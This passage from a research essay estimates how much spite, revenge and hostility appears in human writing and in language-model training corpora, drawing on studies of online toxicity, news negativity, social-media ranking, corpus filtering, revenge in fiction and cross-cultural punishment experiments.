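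We can also infer little about motive from a toxic comment. In a hand-coded sample of 500, 63% were insults, 14% attacked someone's race, politics or other identity, 12% told someone to leave, and 5.5% were threats. About nine in ten toxic replies were one-offs between two accounts, which looks more like losing one's temper in an argument than wanting a particular person to suffer. Repeated pursuit is closer to spite. About 5,700 people were followed from one community to another by an account that abused them. One account harassed a supporter of Donald Trump across 20 threads. Even then, the harasser may have believed that the target deserved it.

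The Danish study comes closest to comparing what the same people do in both settings, but a criminal verdict is a poor measure of spite, because people are also convicted of stealing for money and driving drunk. A direct test would have people play a joy-of-destruction game and then let researchers read their past comments. If the people who destroyed other players' money for no gain also wrote more hostile comments, surveys and experiments on spite would be more useful for predicting how much spite text contains.

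Such a test would also have to measure how much the spiteful players write. The table shows how much text spiteful people would produce if they made up 2% of the population. The last column is calculated as if 18% of that text were hostile, the same share as for Reddit's serial accounts.

| How much spiteful people write compared with others | Their share of all text | Their hostile text as a share of all text |
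|---|---|---|
| A tenth as much | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Half as much | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| The same | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Ten times as much | 17% | 3.1% |

Serial accounts on Reddit wrote a median of 25 comments, a little under half the site's average of 56. If spiteful people behave like them, their hostile comments would make up about 0.2% of all text, a quarter of the toxic share that Kumar and his co-authors found on Reddit.

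## Do news and popular posts overstate hostility?

A cruel post takes up the same amount of a training corpus whether a million people read it or nobody does. Audiences affect training text only indirectly. Writers may learn to produce what gets attention, or the people who build a corpus may choose pages for their popularity. Much of the evidence that "negativity sells" concerns what audiences notice, click or share, so we can infer little from it about a corpus without evidence on how attention affects what people write and which pages are chosen.

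Most of that evidence isn't about spite either. Studies of news usually measure negativity, studies of social media often measure hostility or anger, and the three can come apart:

| Text | Negative in tone? | Hostile in tone? | Spiteful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report that an earthquake has killed 200 people | Yes | No | No |
| A post calling the other party's voters idiots | Yes | Yes | Depends on the motive |
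| A cheerful story about wrecking a cousin's birthday for fun | No | No | Yes |

### Bad news and the body

*Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (Soroka, Fournier and Nir, 2019) tested whether people react more strongly to bad news than to good. The 1,156 participants, in 17 countries on six continents, each watched seven video news stories while sensors on their fingers recorded heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. According to The Psychologist, the stories included a zoo releasing gorillas into the wild, a United Nations war-crimes investigation, and one good and one bad story from the viewer's own country.

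On average, people's heart rates varied more and their skin conductance was higher during the negative stories. MinnPost's *Worldwide humans are more responsive to negative news study suggests* (2019) reports that individuals differed a great deal, and that the samples from some countries would not have shown a significant difference on their own. But each country had only about 68 participants, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

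The result is about arousal, which isn't the same as wanting to see more. It also comes from comparing good news with bad, so it doesn't show whether viewers react more to malice than to bad luck. A war-crimes investigation and a flood are both bad news, but only the first involves people who meant to do harm.

Soroka and his co-authors think this bias helps explain why news around the world is mostly negative, since news organisations want an audience. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 review, editors respond by moving negative, large-scale and unexpected events up the running order and onto front pages, and broadcasters lead with crime and violence.

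However, moving a report of a stabbing from page twelve to page one doesn't change a corpus that contains the whole newspaper. Editors change the corpus only when they give the stabbing more words or more follow-up stories, or drop something else to make room. The counts of crime stories per recorded crime suggest that they do this too, at least for murder.

### What one negative word does to a headline

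The best evidence on what people choose to read comes from Upworthy, an American website known for its clickable headlines. Between January 2013 and April 2015, it tested different headlines for the same story by showing them to visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering about 53,700 headlines seen 205 million times in total.

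The story stayed the same within each experiment, so the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the event. They counted negative words, such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and positive words, such as "love" and "beautiful". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

That 2.3% is a relative increase. Visitors clicked on an average of 1.39% of the headlines they saw, so a negative word would raise clicks from about 139 to 142 per 10,000 viewings. Other differences in wording can matter much more. In one experiment about a child's reaction to a set of cartoons, the best headline had a click rate of 1.10% and the worst 0.66%, although both contained a negative word.

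This pressure is weak. If editors wrote each new batch of headlines in proportion to the clicks on the last batch, the odds of a headline containing the negative word would rise by 2.3% per batch and take about 30 batches to double. The odds may rise faster in practice, because editors can run only the winning headline. But the winner usually differs from its rivals in several ways, so the negative word often won't decide the result. Even if it does, it adds one word to the headline and leaves the article unchanged.

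Robertson and her co-authors also looked at particular emotions, which matter more here than negativity in general. Sadness words raised clicks slightly and fear words lowered them. Anger words had no detectable effect, although the test was too imprecise to rule out a very small one. In exploratory analyses, some combinations of emotions, such as outrage, were associated with more clicks. If readers were strongly drawn to hostility, we would expect anger words to raise clicks more clearly.

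Upworthy presented itself as a positive news outlet, and its visitors may have had gentler tastes than most, but negative words still increased clicks there. *How should we approach negative news in the media?* (2025) reports that negative sentiment in news and headlines appears to have risen over time. That could happen even if the world were no worse. It also need not involve more spite, since more headlines about floods and inflation would have the same effect.

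### Posts about the other side

Hostility seems to affect sharing more than reading. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, collected 2.73 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to the poster's political opponents, such as "leftist" in a post by a conservative outlet, and compared how often people shared the posts, controlling for factors such as follower count.

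| One more word of this kind | Change in sharing |
|---|---|
| Refers to political opponents | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral emotion | +10% |
| Refers to the poster's own side | No significant change |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The 67% averages over two rather different groups. It was 41% for news organisations and 99% for politicians.

Despite the paper's title, the researchers counted mentions of opponents, and a mention can be neutral. One of the most shared posts from a liberal news outlet announced that President Trump had been impeached. Its readers may have enjoyed the news, but the post attacked nobody. Still, each additional word about opponents was associated with about 2.2 times as many "angry" reactions on Facebook, which suggests that hostility is involved.

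Fame probably explains part of the effect, because the increase was 82% for the best-known politicians and 43% for members of Congress in general. Fame can't easily explain the whole effect, since mentions of the poster's own side, which also has famous politicians, made no significant difference. The study is correlational, so we can't be sure that adding an opponent's name to a post would get it more shares.

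The pattern also changes with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025) looked at partisan accounts in July 2024, around the attempt to assassinate Trump and the end of Joe Biden's campaign. Hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement. Right after each event, solidarity became significantly more predictive among supporters of the affected leader.

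Robertson and her co-authors suggest that anger might increase sharing more than clicks because reading is private, while sharing shows other people whose side one is on. Someone may share an attack on a rival party to look loyal, without much wanting to read it or wishing anyone harm.

### What the feed adds

Social media companies also choose which posts to show, usually by predicting what each user will click, share or reply to. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured how this changes what people see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking program would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the tweets without being told to compare two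 feeds.

Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary), and more animosity towards political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Yet users said they valued the ranked feed's political tweets less, by 0.18, and liked its tweets overall only slightly more, by 0.06.

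So people engage with some hostile posts that they would rather not see. When Milli and her co-authors re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and animosity. But almost all the fall in animosity came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so it is hard to attribute all the hostility to ranking tweets by engagement instead of by what users say they want.

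Readers may also have overrated the anger. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote a message and compared the answers with readers' guesses. Readers inferred more outrage than the writers reported. Milli and her co-authors got similar results when they had GPT-4, a language model, rate the tweets, but a model that sees only the words could make the same mistake. This error could explain the difference between feeds only if it were larger for tweets in the ranked feed.

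Other people had already written the tweets in both feeds, so a training corpus of every public tweet would be the same whichever feed Twitter showed. A corpus of only the tweets at the top of ranked feeds would be angrier. An angry feed is therefore a poor guide to how angry a full archive of the site would be.

### Writers learn what gets likes

Ranking could still change the archive over time if people write more of what earns them attention. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested this with 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half the sample had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The other half, who were less engaged in politics, had tweeted about a passenger forcibly removed from a United Airlines plane.

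The researchers trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage. By their definition, a writer expresses outrage when they respond to a perceived moral violation, feel something like anger, disgust or contempt, and blame someone or want them held responsible or punished. Outrage in this sense is closer to vengefulness than to spite in general, and the researchers told the people labelling the training tweets to distinguish it from "pure trolling".

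They then compared each user's outrage on a given day with the likes and shares their outrage had received the day before. When that feedback doubled, users expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. For example, someone whose outraged tweet got ten likes or shares instead of the usual five would go from 100 outraged tweets to 102 or 103.

Brady and his co-authors point out that the effect could build up, and it was stronger for people who had been tweeting for less time. But it would build up only if the feedback kept growing. If each doubling of feedback added 3%, a user who went from five likes to 5,120 (ten doublings) would express about 34% more outrage. Few people's audiences grow that much. In samples of tweets labelled by hand, 52% of those about Kavanaugh contained outrage, compared with 20% of those about United Airlines. The topic may therefore affect the amount of outrage far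 more than the previous day's likes do.

Observational data can't establish that likes cause people to express outrage, so the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through a simulated Twitter feed, then repeatedly chose whether to post an outraged or a neutral tweet and saw how many likes it got. When outraged tweets got more likes, participants chose them more often as the experiment went on. Participants whose feed had been 75% outrage also favoured outraged tweets from the first choice, before they had received any likes, so people copy what others post as well as respond to likes.

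In the second experiment, participants who got more likes for neutral tweets also learned to post more of them, so a community that rewards patient answers should end up with more patient answers. Likes had little effect on negativity in general. Feedback for negative tweets predicted a smaller increase among the politically engaged users and none among the others, which suggests that people learn to condemn wrongdoers more readily than they learn to be gloomy. None of the experiments rewarded participants for hurting someone who had done nothing wrong, so they don't show whether people learn spite in this way.

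*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) argues that journalists have a reason to write more negative articles if people share them more.

### Choosing pages by popularity

Corpus builders can use readers' preferences directly to select text. The best-known example is WebText, which OpenAI built to train GPT-2, an early language model. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) describes how OpenAI collected about eight million documents from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. OpenAI reasoned that three people's approval made a page more likely to be worth reading.

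A rule like this changes $K$ in the odds formula for turning acts into text. $K$ is the survival rate of spiteful text divided by the survival rate of other text. If 30% of links to hostile articles reach three karma and 20% of links to other articles do, $K$ is 1.5, and selection raises the hostile share of a set of articles from 5% to 7.3%.

The 67% from Rathje and his co-authors is not a substitute for those invented rates, because it measures how many shares a post gets, while WebText's selection depended only on whether a link passed a low bar. If neutral posts get 100 shares each and posts about opponents get 167, all of them clear a bar of three, and $K$ is 1. WebText also kept one copy of a page whether it had three karma or 30,000. And it collected the linked pages, not the Reddit comments, so it would have included an article but not a furious argument about it in the comments.

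More recent open corpora mostly start from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and then filter it. FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, uses rules about language, repetition and blocked websites, among other things. FineWeb-Edu is a smaller version that keeps only the pages a trained classifier scored as highly educational. Neither filter requires a page to have been shared or upvoted. An educational filter probably removes a lot of insults, but it may well keep a history of a massacre.

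Popularity still has some influence on which pages are selected. DataComp-LM, another 2024 corpus, used a quality classifier trained partly on high-scoring posts from a Reddit community where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier kept pages that resembled those posts, so it favoured text that looks like a popular explanation rather than whatever goes viral.

Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, includes Reddit comments but drops those with fewer than three votes. One reason its builders gave is that low-scoring comments are more likely to lead to emotionally charged discussion. If they are right, choosing popular comments reduces hostility there, and $K$ is below 1. Whether a popularity rule adds hostility seems to depend on what a site's users reward and where the builders set the cutoff.

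### Why everyday words lean positive

Other evidence suggests that language as a whole leans positive. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds and colleagues (2014) took the most common words from 24 collections of text in ten languages, about 10,000 words per language, and had people rate them. Positive words outnumbered negative ones. The bias was about as strong among rarer words as among very common ones, so it can't be due to a handful of words like "love". Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2012) had found the same bias in four large collections of English in *Positivity of the English Language*. Even Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones (2.83% against 2.62%), though negative words drew more clicks.

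This may seem to contradict the finding that people overreport harm, but the two rest on different comparisons. Dodds and his co-authors compared good words with bad ones. Overreporting is a comparison between text and life. Suppose that people have 1,000 dealings with each other, of which 990 are friendly and ten are harmful. They write one sentence for every ten friendly dealings and two sentences for each harmful one:

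| | Dealings | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 990 (99%) | 99 (83%) |
| Harmful | 10 (1%) | 20 (17%) |

Most of the text is friendly, but it still overstates how common harm is, because people write 20 times as much about each harmful interaction as about each friendly one. Friendly interactions are so much more common that people would have to write about harm at a much higher rate still for most of the text to be negative.

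*Sentiment Analysis of Children and Youth Literature* quotes Dodds and his co-authors as cautioning that their result concerns words in isolation and doesn't mean that all texts will skew positive. Like toxicity scores, ratings of single words can also miss spite altogether. For example, "She smiled, thanked her sister for the beautiful necklace and dropped it in the river" consists mostly of pleasant and neutral words.

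## How much revenge is there in fiction, and how is it judged?

The amount of violence in fiction isn't limited by the amount in real life, because a novelist can invent as many murders as she likes. It can also change quickly. According to *The association between the rise of gun violence in popular US primetime television dramas and homicides*, 22.4% of segments in these dramas contained violence in 2000, 41.4% in 2011 and 27.1% in 2018. The FBI's national murder rate, by contrast, was lower in 2011 than in either of the other two years.

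To find out how much revenge fiction contains, someone has to count it, and researchers have mostly counted television and film.

### Violence and motive on television

The largest count is the National Television Violence Study, which Barbara J. Wilson, one of its researchers, describes in an encyclopedia article of the same name. Between 1994 and 1997, the team recorded more than 8,000 hours of American television on 23 channels, and trained students coded every violent act. They counted only intentional physical harm to a living being, or a credible threat of it. The study therefore misses much of what people would call spite, such as a character shredding his brother's only photograph of their mother.

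About 60% of programmes contained violence. In 71% of violent scenes, nobody showed remorse, criticised the violence or punished it at the time. More than a third of violent programmes had bad characters who were never punished, and fewer than 5% had an antiviolence theme.

Hwang (2001), in *Violence on American Television*, used data from the study's third year to compare violence by good characters with violence by bad ones, leaving out mixed or neutral characters. Violence counted as justified if the plot presented it as morally right in the circumstances.

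| | Good characters | Bad characters |
|---|---|---|
| Violent interactions per hour | 1.83 | 2.78 |
| Motive was to protect life | 56.9% | 6.0% |
| Plot presented the violence as justified | 64.1% | 5.2% |

The coders recorded retaliation as a separate motive, but Hwang merged it into a broader group, so the thesis gives no figure for revenge. Good characters were protecting life in 56.9% of cases, which leaves at most 43.1% for retaliation. Since 64.1% of their violence was justified, at least 7.2% was justified for some other reason than protecting life. Some of that could well have been revenge.

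Bad characters committed 44.8% of their violence for personal gain, so that share does not meet the economists' test for spite. There was no category for cruelty for its own sake. Coders would probably have put it under "mental instability" or "other", and the group containing those categories accounted for 19.6% of bad characters' violence. If so, pure spite motivated only a minority of the violence, even among villains.

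An older study found even more approval of heroes' violence. Hwang reports that Potter and Ware watched two weeks of prime-time television in the 1980s and found that the programmes portrayed 97% of heroes' violent acts as justified and 92% as rewarded. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Potter and Ware defined harm more broadly and heroes are a narrower group than good characters who commit violence.

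Professional wrestling, which is scripted, provides the most direct evidence on retaliation. Lachlan, Tamborini and colleagues (2009), in *The Spiral of Violence*, compared each act of violence with the reprisal it provoked, and found that in most exchanges the reprisal was worse than the original offence. Outside matches, wrestlers routinely started fights for reasons that most people would consider unacceptable, and the retaliation escalated. This was true both of wrestlers the audience was meant to like and of those it was meant to hate. But wrestling is built around feuds, so we can't use it to estimate how much revenge there is in other fiction.

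### Killing in film dialogue and revenge in film plots

Film dialogue is closer to training text, since transcripts and subtitles can end up in a corpus. In a *JAMA Pediatrics* study, Fotouhi, Tohidi and colleagues searched the dialogue of 166,534 films released between 1970 and 2020 for the verbs "kill" and "murder". These verbs became more common over that period, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased*. ABC Action News' *Violence and death getting mentioned more often in movie scripts study finds* reports that the increase occurred across all genres, and quotes Fotouhi as saying that characters refer to killing far more often than it happens in real life.

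The researchers meant the count to be conservative. According to the University of Pennsylvania's account, they included sentences such as "She killed X" but left out questions, negations and passive sentences, along with other kinds of violence such as stabbing. This makes the trend more credible, but the count doesn't distinguish revenge from other killing. For example, it would include "He killed her for the insurance" but miss "I'll make him pay for this."

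Plot summaries can be better evidence, because people label them by theme. *MPST* (Kar, Maharjan and colleagues, 2018) matched summaries of 14,828 films from IMDb and Wikipedia with tags that users of film websites had added. The most common tag was "murder", on 5,732 films (39%), followed by "violence" on 4,426 (30%), "flashback" on 2,937 and "romantic" on 2,906 (both about 20%).

"Revenge" is also one of the tags. In *Multi-view Story Characterization from Movie Plot Synopses and Reviews* (2019), a later paper on tagging films, three human judges chose it for *A Time to Kill*, in which a father shoots the men who raped his daughter. Revenge isn't among the four most common tags, so it is on at most 2,906 films, or about a fifth. The share of films with a revenge plot could be higher, because users tag whatever strikes them and half the films have only one or two tags. But a film tagged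 "revenge" may be mostly about something else.

None of these studies covers written fiction. There doesn't seem to be any large count of revenge in novels, folktales or fan fiction, which is a serious gap because most of the fiction in a language model's training text is written stories. Stith Thompson's *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*, a catalogue of recurring story elements, has a chapter on rewards and punishments, but it lists each motif once, however many tales it appears in.

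Researchers already have the methods to count mentions of revenge in fiction. *Towards a computational history of modernism in European literary history* counted verbs for characters' inner lives in novels from 1840 to 1920 in nine languages, and someone could do the same with "avenge", "repay" and "get even". That count would miss revenge that the narrator never names.

### Why audiences enjoy retribution

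If audiences like to see wrongdoers suffer, we would expect writers to depict it often. The main theory of why they like it is disposition theory, which the psychologist Dolf Zillmann developed with several colleagues. *Disposition Theory in Popular Films* explains that viewers constantly monitor what characters do, and come to like those who behave morally and dislike those who don't. They enjoy a story more when good things happen to the characters they like and bad things happen to those they dislike. On this theory, viewers enjoy a villain's suffering only if the villain's behaviour has first made them dislike him or her.

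Raney and Bryant (2002), in *Moral Judgment and Crime Drama*, describe an early experiment in which Zillmann and Bryant showed children one of three versions of a filmed fairy tale. The retaliation for a provocation was too mild, fair or too severe, depending on the version. Four-year-olds enjoyed the tale more when the punishment was harsher. Seven- and eight-year-olds enjoyed the fair version much more than either of the others.

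The older children evidently wanted the wrongdoer to get what he deserved, and they enjoyed the story less if he suffered more than that. Their preference looks more like vengefulness than general spite. It is hard to reconcile with the popularity of wrestling, where reprisals usually go too far, although wrestling fans may watch for something other than justice.

Raney and Bryant argued that disposition theory relied too much on feelings about characters, so they added a separate judgement about whether the punishment fits the crime. To test this, they showed 71 people an eight-minute film about an arrogant college basketball star who attacks his kindly old coach. A security guard wounds the player in a scuffle, and the player gets two years in prison. Viewers who felt more sympathy for the coach enjoyed the film more (a standardised effect of 0.36), as did viewers who thought the player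 deserved his punishment (0.27). Together these explained 21% of the variation in enjoyment.

This is modest support. Everyone saw the same punishment, so the experiment couldn't show how people would have responded if the player had gone free or lost a leg. People who were enjoying the film may also have become more involved and rated everything higher. But the two judgements were barely correlated (0.19, not statistically significant), which suggests that they are different.

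Raney later proposed a bigger change. In *The dynamics of moral judgment and emotional disposition regarding characters*, Ellinghaus (2012) says the original theory assumes that people judge a character's behaviour and then decide whether to like him. Drawing on Raney's 2004 work, Ellinghaus suggests that liking can come first and affect the moral judgement. We may forgive the hero for breaking a man's fingers because we already know he is the hero. If so, approval of revenge in a story depends on who takes it as well as on what its victim did.

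More recent experiments support the core of the theory, with some qualifications. In a preregistered test that varied both a character's morality and the story's ending, moral behaviour made readers like the character and hope things would turn out well. Readers also wanted characters they liked to do immoral things when this improved the characters' chances. The theory was better at predicting how much readers liked the ending than how much they enjoyed the whole story.

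Neuroscience News' *Revenge is more enjoyable than forgiveness; at least in stories* reports a study in which participants read 15 short narratives where wrongdoers were punished too lightly, fairly or too harshly. Participants were quickest to decide whether they liked a story when the punishment was fair. The researcher Matthew Grizzard takes this as a sign that people have a gut sense of what a wrongdoer deserves. Participants also expected stories of revenge to be more fun than stories of forgiveness, but they considered the forgiveness stories more meaningful.

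In *Comeuppance* (2007), the literary scholar William Flesch argues that people evolved to keep track of who cooperates and who cheats, and to want cheats punished even when they aren't the victims. Fiction appeals to the same habit. Its heroes often punish a cheat even when doing so harms them, and readers want to see them rewarded for it. On this view, punishment is central to storytelling because readers care about fairness, rather than because they like cruelty.

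Flesch's argument is plausible, but it is based on readings of literature and on other people's experiments, and it doesn't show how much revenge there is in fiction. It may also make real punishers seem better than they are, since they often just want to end up better off than the person they punish, a motive that a novelist can leave out.

### The villain and the avenger

A model that learns from stories will meet a lot of harm, and it matters how the stories judge it. If the harm is a villain's spite, the story usually condemns it. If the harm is a hero's revenge, the story often approves. The following invented plot contains both:

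| Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|
| Marek kept bees and sold the honey at the market. | Neither |
| One night his neighbour Tobias poured petrol into the hives, simply because he liked to see Marek lose things. | Describes spite |
| The whole village agreed that it was a wicked thing to do. | Condemns spite |
| Marek's daughter Ilse waited until the river was high, then cut Tobias's boat loose and watched it break up on the weir. | Describes vengeance |
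| She slept well for the first time since summer. | Endorses vengeance |
| In the morning the baker gave her a loaf and wouldn't take her money. | Endorses vengeance |

The narrator openly condemns Tobias but only implies that Ilse was right, by giving her a good night's sleep and the free loaf. Neither of the last two sentences mentions revenge or contains a hostile word. Tobias may have slept well too, but readers would take that as a sign of how wicked he was.

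A different last sentence would reverse the judgement: "In the morning she learned that Tobias had borrowed the boat from a widow who lived by fishing." Ilse's act and the count of vengeful acts would stay the same, but the story would now be a warning against revenge.

This matters for the worry that Macé and his co-authors raised about imitation. A story that condemns Tobias gives a model an example of spite together with the reasons people dislike it. A story that rewards Ilse gives it an example of harming someone for an old wrong, with no deterrent purpose, as something decent people do. If stories like Ilse's are common, fiction could teach approval of vengefulness much more effectively than approval of spite. (Whether a model takes on the character of the villains whose lines it reads is a separate question, which only experiments can answer.)

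The television figures suggest that the difference in judgement is real. In Hwang's data, the plot justified good characters' violence about twelve times as often as bad characters' violence. But violence that the plot didn't justify wasn't necessarily condemned. Hwang found no meaningful difference between good and bad characters in how often someone in the scene praised or punished their violence. Viewers often had to work out for themselves that the villain was wrong, presumably from his role in the story.

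Another advantage fictional avengers have over real ones is that the author can guarantee the target's guilt. In real life the case is often weaker, and outsiders in the Dutch survey thought the offences much milder than the people who wanted revenge did. Readers of the beekeeper's story know that Tobias poisoned the hives and why, whereas a real Ilse might only suspect him because she had smelled petrol. A model that learned about revenge from fiction would therefore see many cases in which the avenger was right about the facts and few in which she had blamed the wrong person.

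Raney and Bryant think people probably accept harsher punishments for fictional characters than they would recommend in real life, which is a good reason not to take approval of fictional revenge too literally. Someone who cheers when a fictional gangster falls into a furnace may still want real gangsters to get a fair trial. The story won't include that reservation, although the same corpus will contain plenty of other text about fair trials.

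### Stories that warn against revenge

Many stories teach restraint. In one of Aesop's fables, a horse wants revenge on a stag and lets a man bridle and ride him so that they can chase it. The horse gets his revenge, but the man keeps him. Even in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, perhaps the most famous revenge novel, the hero doubts himself after his schemes lead to a child's death, and he lets his last enemy go. Avengers in Elizabethan and Jacobean tragedy usually die.

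It is hard to say how common such stories are. The television study found an antiviolence theme in under 5% of programmes that contained violence, even though its definition was fairly broad. Hwang explains that a programme qualified if, for instance, characters discussed alternatives to violence or the plot dwelt on the victim's suffering. But the study's figure doesn't cover nonviolent programmes, such as a drama in which a woman decides not to ruin her sister, so the best examples of restraint may be missing. Writers also have some reason to include forgiveness because readers were found to consider it more meaningful, particularly if they care more about admiration than sales.

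Lessons in stories are harder to count than murders, because readers can draw different lessons from the same story. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which compares the morals that people and language models find in stories from different cultures, treats a story's moral as a matter of interpretation with no single correct answer. One reader of the beekeeper's story might conclude that bullies get what they deserve, and another that a small community should have a proper court.

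It is also unclear how well models connect a lesson to the events that illustrate it. *MORABLES* (2025) tested models on fables paired with their morals. The largest models were usually accurate but gave inconsistent answers in some versions of the test, and small changes to the material showed that they relied partly on memorised fables. A model that can recite the moral of the horse and the stag might not apply it to an unfamiliar story.

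### How much of a corpus is fiction?

Revenge in fiction would matter little if developers trained models on hardly any fiction. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists books among the usual sources, alongside web pages and academic papers, but the share of books has varied greatly across the models and corpora whose makeup is public.

OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018 on about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure. For GPT-3 in 2020, it drew 16% of the training mix from two collections of books that it barely described. The Pile, an open corpus that the research group EleutherAI released the same year, was about 15% books. Books made up 4.5% of the training mix for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023. Dolma, the Allen Institute's open corpus, took its books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright works.

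| Model or corpus | Year | Share from books |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2018 | 100% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 16% |
| The Pile | 2020 | 15% |
| LLaMA | 2023 | 4.5% |
| Dolma | 2024 | 0.2% |

Books' share shrank mainly because developers added so much web text. *Autoregressive Pre-Training on Pixels and Texts* (2024) breaks down what appears to be an early version of Dolma, in which web pages supplied about 2.6 trillion of 3.1 trillion tokens. Developers can also repeat some sources during training. LLaMA's developers trained it on its books about twice and on most of its web pages about once, so the table's figure for LLaMA is the books' share of training, which is larger than their share of the collected text.

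Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that roughly a third of the titles in Books3, the largest book collection in the Pile, were fiction. Books3 made up 12% of the Pile, so its fiction would be about 4% of the Pile if novels are as long as other books. Fiction in the Pile's two smaller book collections would bring the total to between 5% and 7%, depending on how much of the older material is fiction.

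As a rough estimate, suppose that a fifth of novels are revenge stories, the highest share consistent with the film tags, and that a tenth of the text in each is about the revenge itself. Then 2% of the text of fiction would be about revenge. Fiction makes up 6% of the Pile, so revenge in fiction would make up 0.12% of it. In Dolma, revenge in books would make up only 0.004% of the corpus, even if every book were a novel. The assumptions about novels are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for books to make revenge a large part of Dolma.

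These figures leave out fiction on ordinary web pages, such as fan fiction, short stories and film summaries. There could be far more of it than there is in Dolma's books, and much of it is recent, while out-of-copyright novels reflect the moral attitudes of a century ago or more. This fiction is now easier to find. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, one of which is creative writing. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) gives every document in a corpus of 24 trillion tokens labels that include topic and format. Researchers could use these labels to find stories, then count how many involve revenge and record how it is judged.

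For most leading commercial models, nobody outside the company can do even that much, because developers mostly don't publish what is in their training data. Lawsuits have revealed a little. In June 2025 an American judge, William Alsup, found that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and bought and scanned millions more. It used some of these collections for training, he found. His ruling shows that at least one large developer badly wanted books, but it doesn't give the share of the training text they made up or how many were novels.

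## Does text from more spiteful societies contain more spite?

In some cities, people pay to punish generous strangers about as readily as selfish ones, while in others they rarely punish the generous. If such differences carry over into writing, the amount of spite in a corpus could depend on where its text comes from, and a model might behave worse in some languages than in others.

### Sixteen cities

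The best-known comparison is *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), an experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Students played in groups of four for ten rounds, and in each round every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. Each token in the pool paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor got back only 0.4. If everyone gave everything, each player earned 32 tokens instead of 20, but any one of them could earn more by giving nothing.

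In one version of the game, players then saw what the others had given and could punish them. Each token they spent took three from the target, and nobody learned who had punished them. Punishment counts as antisocial if the target gave at least as much as the punisher.

Antisocial punishment was highest in Muscat and lowest in Boston. In some cities, students punished those who matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as those who gave less. The cities differed much less in how harshly students punished low contributors.

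| City | Rank for antisocial punishment | Average contribution without punishment (out of 20) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 1 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 2 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Riyadh | 3 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Copenhagen | 9 | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 15 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 16 | 9.3 | 18.0 |

The option to punish nearly doubled contributions in Boston but did not raise them in Muscat. Across the 16 cities, contributions tended to be lower where there was more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

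Herrmann and his co-authors found that antisocial punishment was harsher in cities where civic norms and the rule of law were weaker. They measured civic norms by how strongly people in each country condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging in the World Values Survey, and used a national index for the rule of law.

Much of this punishment was probably revenge. Across the whole sample, students punished high contributors more if they had been punished themselves in the previous round, though the effect was clear in only seven of the cities. They couldn't know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Other students may have wanted to get ahead, since punishment cost them less than it cost the target, or may have resented people who made them look stingy. So the ranking may reflect vengefulness more than spite in general.

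### How stable is the ranking?

Later experiments support the basic finding but suggest that the game matters as well as the place. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015), participants in southern Europe played the usual game, and antisocial punishment again damaged cooperation. In a second game, where the lowest contribution determined what the whole group earned, participants from the same culture punished significantly less, and punishment greatly increased contributions.

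Uncertainty can also increase antisocial punishment. *The cost of noise* reports online experiments in which the effect of punishing someone was partly random. Participants punished more, and the extra antisocial punishment cancelled out any benefit to cooperation. A city's score might therefore depend partly on how predictable students thought the effects of punishment would be.

*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* varied how many players cooperated in a two-player game and found signs that more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment, the opposite of the pattern across cities. The paper notes that the cross-cultural evidence is only correlational, and that low cooperation could result from antisocial punishment rather than cause it.

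This makes "a more spiteful society" a riskier description than "a city where students punished more antisocially in this game", though it doesn't make the differences between cities unreal.

### From students to authors

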